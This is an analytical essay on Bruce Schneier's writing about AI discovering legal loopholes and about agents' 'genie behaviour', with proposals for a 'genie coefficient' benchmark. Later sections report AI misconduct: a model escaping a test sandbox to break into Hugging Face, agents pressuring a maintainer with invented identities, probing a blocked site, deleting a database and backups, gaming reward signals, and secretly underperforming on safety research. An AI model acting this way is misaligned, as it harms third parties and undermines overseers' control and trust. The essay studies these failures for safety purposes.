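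The German work that Schneier discussed in *AIs Hacking the Law*, a November 2026 post on Schneier on Security, comes closer to real law. The researchers believe that nobody had previously recorded any of the vulnerabilities they found. They published a selection with possible exploits but responsibly left out any they thought could cause serious harm, so the public examples are the mild ones. The passage Schneier quotes gives no count or failure rate, so it doesn't show how often the models were right. He was more cautious than in May, writing, "Still in its early stages, but definitely something that's coming."

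People can exploit legal flaws to cause disruption as well as to make money. *Legal Zero-Days* (2025), named after the security term for a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, warns that someone might use undiscovered flaws in law to paralyse government oversight at a critical moment. Slow courts add to the danger, because a few months of confusion might be enough even if the attacker eventually lost.

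### Who gains from the loopholes

In his 2023 book, *A Hacker's Mind*, Schneier adds that wealthy people can hire experts to find hacks and gain more from each hack because they have more money at stake. They also have the influence to get their hacks accepted as normal, while the authorities tend to shut down hacks by people without influence. He had already applied this argument to AI in the 2021 report, predicting that an AI would find a new tax loophole because some wealthy person wanted one.

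In his review, Pluralistic's *Bruce Schneier's A Hacker's Mind* (2023), the writer Cory Doctorow described how a hack becomes normal. A company can defend an unusual reading of the tax code in court, or lobby Congress to legalise that reading before a judge rejects it. Doctorow, whose wedding rings Schneier designed, admired the book but complained that it explains the sources of the problem better than it lays out a programme for fixing them. Schneier had acknowledged a similar limit in his 2021 report, where he called the redesign of government "well beyond the scope of this paper".

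Schneier has been less consistent about whether AI will strengthen those already in power. In 2021 he wrote that AI would reinforce existing power structures. When asked about this in GrowthPolicy's *Bruce Schneier on His New Book, a Hacker's Mind*, he said AI would dismantle them if earlier technological revolutions were any guide, though nobody knew how. Both could happen if technology companies displace an older elite. In the same interview, he called for a publicly funded, openly designed AI model as a counterweight to corporate ones.

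A field experiment on property tax partly supports each view. In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) offered households a chatbot that helped them decide whether to appeal against their tax assessments. Access to it raised the share who appealed without hiring an agent from 41.4% to 50.5%. The increase was smaller among less-advantaged households, so the chatbot may have widened the gap in appeals even though both groups could use it. An appeal is a legal right, not a loophole, but if free help with a standard form favours better-off households, AI whose work a tax lawyer must check will probably favour them more.

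### AI personas in politics

Schneier's 2021 forecast for politics focused more on influencing people than on rewriting rules. He expected "persona bots", AI accounts that pose as ordinary members of a gardening or model railway group, chat about the hobby for months and occasionally post something political. Earlier campaigns were crude. Of the 22 million comments the US Federal Communications Commission received on its internet rules in 2017, 1.3 million came from one template with a few words changed. Better AI would make each fake comment look different. Schneier accepted that one persona could not move public opinion, but he worried that millions of them could change what people think their neighbours believe.

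Schneier thought the danger came from AI's speed and scale, and did not assume that an AI would argue better than a person. Language models have since matched or beaten people in written debates, so he may have been too cautious on that point.

It is less clear how well the covert approach works. According to figures Schneier cites, bots posted about a fifth of all political tweets during the 2016 US election, but this doesn't show that they changed anyone's mind. A persona that mostly talks about gardening also has few chances to argue, and may lose much of a skilled debater's advantage.

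An AI that openly makes its case may therefore be the stronger political tool. But his forecast was mainly about crowds of apparent neighbours who all seem to agree, which are different from a chatbot that one person consults. And his warning about public consultations doesn't depend on persuasion, because a million distinct comments can bury the real ones.

### Testing bills and patching laws

Schneier's main remedy is to use the same AI on laws before they pass. A legislator, a watchdog or a journalist could run a bill through it and publish the loopholes, making them part of the debate. As with software, he expected defenders to win in the end, after a transition made dangerous by the many flaws still in old laws. Liu and colleagues propose using their method the same way, with experts checking its findings. Blair-Stanek and colleagues have shared all 36 of their reconstructed strategies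 with IRS researchers but released only five to the public.

AI may also increase the amount of law that needs to be tested for loopholes. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law* (2025) warns that AI could draft separate provisions for thousands of special cases, and that the people directing it could hide their own preferences among them. By Schneier's reasoning, more provisions mean more interactions between them, and so more loopholes. A legislature that used AI both to write and to check bills could end up with a longer and less secure tax code than it has now.

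The other remedy is to make law easier to patch, so institutions can respond to a new hack about as quickly as a software company does. *Can we rely on law*, an article on the forum LessWrong, argues that legal tools can keep up with superhuman loophole discovery if institutions prepare for it. Courts already patch law when they reject a scheme. But the economist Henry Thompson warns in *Hyperlaw* (2026) that cheaper legal work may increase the burden on courts, even as precedent changes faster in some areas.

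Writing rules quickly can also cause problems, as the 2017 tax act showed. Liu and colleagues' experiment had a similar problem with its automatic patches. They continued the experiment for 100 rounds in five of the rule systems, and the model kept finding loopholes throughout, often by obeying the wording of the latest patch while keeping the trick it was meant to stop. The best scores came early, so the later loopholes tended to be worth less. Rapid patching may therefore reduce the damage from loopholes without ever eliminating them.

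Some patches are also easier to make than others. The IRS could rule quickly on prepaid property tax because it only had to interpret a law that Congress had already passed. A legislature could make more patches this way by giving agencies more power to close loopholes. That would help with schemes that nobody foresaw, but it would also let lobbyists focus on agencies, which are smaller and less visible than Congress.

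None of this helps much when the people in charge know about a loophole and leave it open. Managers of private equity and hedge funds are paid partly with a share of the fund's profits, called carried interest. US tax law treats much of that share as a capital gain, taxed at a lower rate than wages. Schneier notes that fund managers have used the loophole for decades and that several administrations have tried to close it, but that legislators have never resisted lobbyists for long enough to do so. By now it is hard to call the tax break unintended, and if it is still a hack, it is a hack of Congress. An AI that found it now would give legislators no new information.

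## AI systems that break rules nobody told them to break

Schneier warns that an AI given an innocent request may hack a system while carrying it out, without malice from anyone. In his November 2026 essay, *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, he calls this "the weirdest and potentially the most destabilizing" kind of AI hacking. It differs from his other scenario, in which someone uses an AI to look for loopholes on purpose, as a bank might do with the tax code.

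### How an incomplete goal becomes a hack

Many AI systems learn by trial and error. The designers choose a number to measure success, and training strengthens whatever behaviour raises it. But the number never covers everything the designers want. Training tries many behaviours, including ones nobody had considered, and some raise the number while defeating the designers' purpose.

One example in Schneier's 2021 report is a simulated task in which an AI had to stack blocks. The designers scored the AI by the height of one block's bottom face. If the blocks are 5 cm cubes, that face is at 0 cm when the block is on the table and at 5 cm when the block is on top of another. But turning the block upside down on the table also puts that face at 5 cm, because it is now on top. Flipping the block is easier than stacking it and earns the same score, so the AI learned to flip it.

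Measuring the height of the block's centre would fix this, because the centre is 2.5 cm high when the block is flipped and 7.5 cm high when it is stacked. But then a robot arm could score just as well by holding the block in the air. The designers could add a rule against that too, and the arm could then find another hack. Schneier concludes that there will always be hacks the programmers didn't anticipate, which is more plausible for a task on the open internet than for stacking two blocks on a table.

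Similar things happen outside simulations. A programmer who wanted his robot vacuum to stop bumping into furniture rewarded it for not triggering its bumper sensors. The vacuum learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back.

The same kind of search also produces tricks that people like. In 2015 an AI taught itself to play the video game Breakout and, without being told about the tactic, perfected tunnelling through a column of bricks to bounce the ball off the back wall. Training rewards welcome and unwelcome surprises alike when the designers leave what distinguishes them out of the score.

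### Volkswagen and the explainability problem

Schneier uses the Volkswagen emissions-testing scandal to show how this could happen in a real product. The cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. The engineers knew they were cheating, but Schneier argues that an AI might find the same trick without understanding that it harmed people or broke the law. In 2021 he wrote that an AI "doesn't understand the abstract concept of cheating".

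Schneier uses the analogy to claim that the AI wouldn't know it was cheating and that people wouldn't be able to tell. He calls the second point the explainability problem. His example is Deep Patient, a system that researchers trained in 2015 on the medical records of about 700,000 people. It was good at predicting disease, including schizophrenia, which doctors find almost impossible to predict. But it gave no reasons for its predictions, so a doctor could only trust them or ignore them.

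Some of this argument holds up better than the rest. Many current language models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives researchers far more to examine than Deep Patient did, though a written explanation may leave things out. Schneier repeats the Volkswagen argument in his 2026 essay with only small changes. He now says that AIs "don't necessarily" understand the values people take for granted, and that they don't understand context "in the same way" as people.

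### Genies with passwords

Schneier compared AI to a genie in 2021, and in 2026 he named the problem "genie behaviour". By then the comparison had become more practical, which Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, attribute to the "harness", the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools such as a browser and sets how long it can work without checking back. A voice assistant that misunderstood a request was annoying, but an agent with a harness can act on the misunderstanding.

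An agent may complete its task and still do a lot that nobody asked for. The software developer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable to track down a stray scroll bar in a web application. While finding the bug, it also opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool and set up a local web server. Willison called it "relentlessly proactive".

The most serious incident that Schneier relies on happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI could hack. OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that normally prevent hacking and had confined the AI to an isolated environment. The AI got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. Schneier and Raghavan write in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) that one unreleased model was responsible, but Schneier writes in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the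 Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) that there were two, one of them GPT-5.6 Sol.

Schneier and Raghavan stress that nobody instructed the AI to do this. But OpenAI had instructed it to hack, and had removed the filters so that it would, without specifying whom it should not hack.

The UK's AI Security Institute released figures the next month, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. The institute had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet, with 19 such actions in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its misuse filters off, took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who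 refused.

These tests show that current agents can do such things and sometimes will. They don't show how often an agent would do them during an ordinary task such as booking a flight, because both tests set the AI a hacking task and at least some of the models had no filters. The count of 17 actions also doesn't show that Mythos 5 is eight or nine times worse than its rival, since one run can contain several actions and the quoted figures don't include the number of runs for each model.

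In his September post on genie behaviour, Schneier quotes the research firm Transluce on OpenAI agents asked to find the average government spending per person on skin medicines in parts of Australia. When a government statistics site blocked the download, the agents probed it for vulnerabilities, and they eventually got the file another way. Schneier rightly points out that the file was public and that press reports of a hacked health service were overblown. The case is still better evidence for his theory than the Hugging Face attack, and more relevant to ordinary use, because the request was ordinary and nothing in it hinted at hacking.

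Raghavan and Schneier (2026) add two everyday cases in *AIs as Modern Genies*. One agent ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups. Another got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. Both illustrate the behavior well, but nobody knows how many millions of tasks agents have completed without incident.

Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects to calling these systems "rogue" because the word makes software sound human. Schneier objects because it shifts responsibility away from the people who gave the instructions, often the AI companies. He had used the word in the title of his August post.

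### The genie coefficient

Schneier and Raghavan's remedy begins with measuring the gap between what a user asked for and what the agent did, judged by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. Existing benchmarks measure whether an agent finishes a task. The proposed measure, which doesn't have a formula yet, is called the "genie coefficient," a pun on the Gini coefficient that economists use to measure inequality.

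It would cover two kinds of behaviour. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted King Midas his wish, takes the request too literally. Asked to deal with spam calls, it changes your phone number. A "golem" genie does the right thing but harms everything around it. Asked for a concert ticket, it poses as millions of buyers and crowds out everyone else in the queue. Ordinary mistakes, such as fetching the wrong quarter's figures, don't count, and neither do cases where an outsider has tricked the agent.

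To measure this, testers would build a walled-off copy of a real system and give the agent tasks with tempting shortcuts that a reasonable person would reject. Some tasks would be impossible to complete honestly. Testers could also give the same request in several contexts that call for different responses. They would run each model in several harnesses to see which limits make a difference, and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. They would also need to penalise excessive caution, because otherwise an agent that refused every task or never stopped asking questions would get a perfect score.

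Much of this depends on human judgement. Reasonable people disagree about how pushy an assistant should be when it seeks a refund, and what counts as pushy differs between countries. Someone also has to set the weights, which means deciding how many fake legal letters are as bad as one deleted database.

Rare failures are also hard to catch. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which a model had reached the internet and broken into another organisation's systems, according to a *Register* article that a reader quoted under Schneier and Raghavan's essay. That is about one incident in 47,000 runs, compared with one in 12 runs that involved unsanctioned action in the UK institute's challenge. The two rates count somewhat different things, but the measured rate clearly depends heavily on the choice of test. At Anthropic's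 rate, a benchmark of 1,000 runs would miss the problem about 98% of the time. Testers would need roughly 141,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Finally, the coefficient would itself be an incomplete goal. Schneier and Raghavan cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, yet they want AI companies to compete on their measure. A company that trained its models to score well might get models that behave reasonably when a task looks like a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. Keeping the test tasks secret and comparing the results with records of real use would help.

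### Do the models know?

Schneier's claim that an AI has no concept of cheating was reasonable in 2021, when his examples were systems that learned to kick simulated footballs. It is much less plausible for language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including accounts of the Volkswagen scandal. It is hard to say whether a model "knows" anything in the human sense, but easier to say whether its reasoning or behaviour distinguishes between what people want from it and what will score well.

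AI systems sometimes reason explicitly about dishonest ways to score well. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a training exercise in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 worked out that the published answer to a question was wrong but that the answer key would probably reward it anyway. The model then weighed giving the honest answer against getting the higher score. Another model, GLM-5.3, wrote of its concern that "dishonest hacks could poison training data". These individual examples show that such reasoning occurs, but not how common it is.

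A 2025 paper on "self-jailbreaking" seems relevant but fits less well. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *Research on Models Engaging in Genie-Like Behavior*, several open models became more likely to help with harmful requests after harmless training in maths or coding. They identified the requests as harmful, then justified complying by inventing an innocent purpose. Schneier classes this as genie-like behaviour, but the user gets what he asked for. The model goes against its developer's wishes, which the genie coefficient as proposed doesn't measure.

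The UK institute's worst case also counts against the 2021 claim. Inventing people to pressure a maintainer makes little sense unless something in the system represents the maintainer as likely to refuse. Schneier and Raghavan also mention research in which AIs under pressure used tools they had been told not to use. Those AIs had an explicit rule, so incomplete instructions can't fully explain why they broke it.

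So the 2021 claim is no longer true in general. In September 2026, Raghavan and Schneier still wrote that understanding the unstated context of a request "is not yet among" AI's skills. That is also too sweeping, although models do still misinterpret people, and the gym agent may never have taken into account the people whose places it cancelled.

### What would fix it

An agent that goes wrong because it misunderstands what the user wants needs more context. Networking Nerd's *AI Isn't a Genie, It's an Intern* argues that agents should notice when they are missing context and ask before starting work, and that users should treat the questions as a feature. Better models should also help. Schneier and Raghavan expect genie behaviour to decline, just as AI's vulnerability to hidden malicious instructions has declined.

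That expectation is less safe if the agent understands what the user wants and takes the shortcut anyway. Explaining more won't help much then, and a more capable agent may only find better shortcuts. Developers would have to change what training rewards, for instance by giving credit when an agent reports that it couldn't finish the task. To tell whether an agent misunderstands the user or knowingly takes the shortcut, they could ask it separately whether the user would accept a particular shortcut, then compare its answer with what it does.

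In Schneier's AI version of the Volkswagen story, nobody knows about the cheating and so nobody can report it. A model that recognises cheating could report it, but may not do so unprompted. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, a case that N8 Programs also cites. The drop in quality was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

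Limits in the harness help in either case, as long as they work. An agent that has no way to cancel other people's bookings won't cancel them, regardless of what it understands.

Someone also has to be liable when the limits fail. Schneier and Raghavan suggest that users should be responsible only for the plain intent of their requests, and that anything beyond this is the AI's misbehaviour. Chris Heinz, a reader, objected in a comment on their essay that a construction company that knowingly builds a bridge from unreliable steel can't excuse itself by saying it didn't intend a collapse. His objection is strongest against the companies that build and sell agents, because they know more about the failures than their customers do and, after the summer of 2026, would find it hard to call another such break-in unforeseeable.
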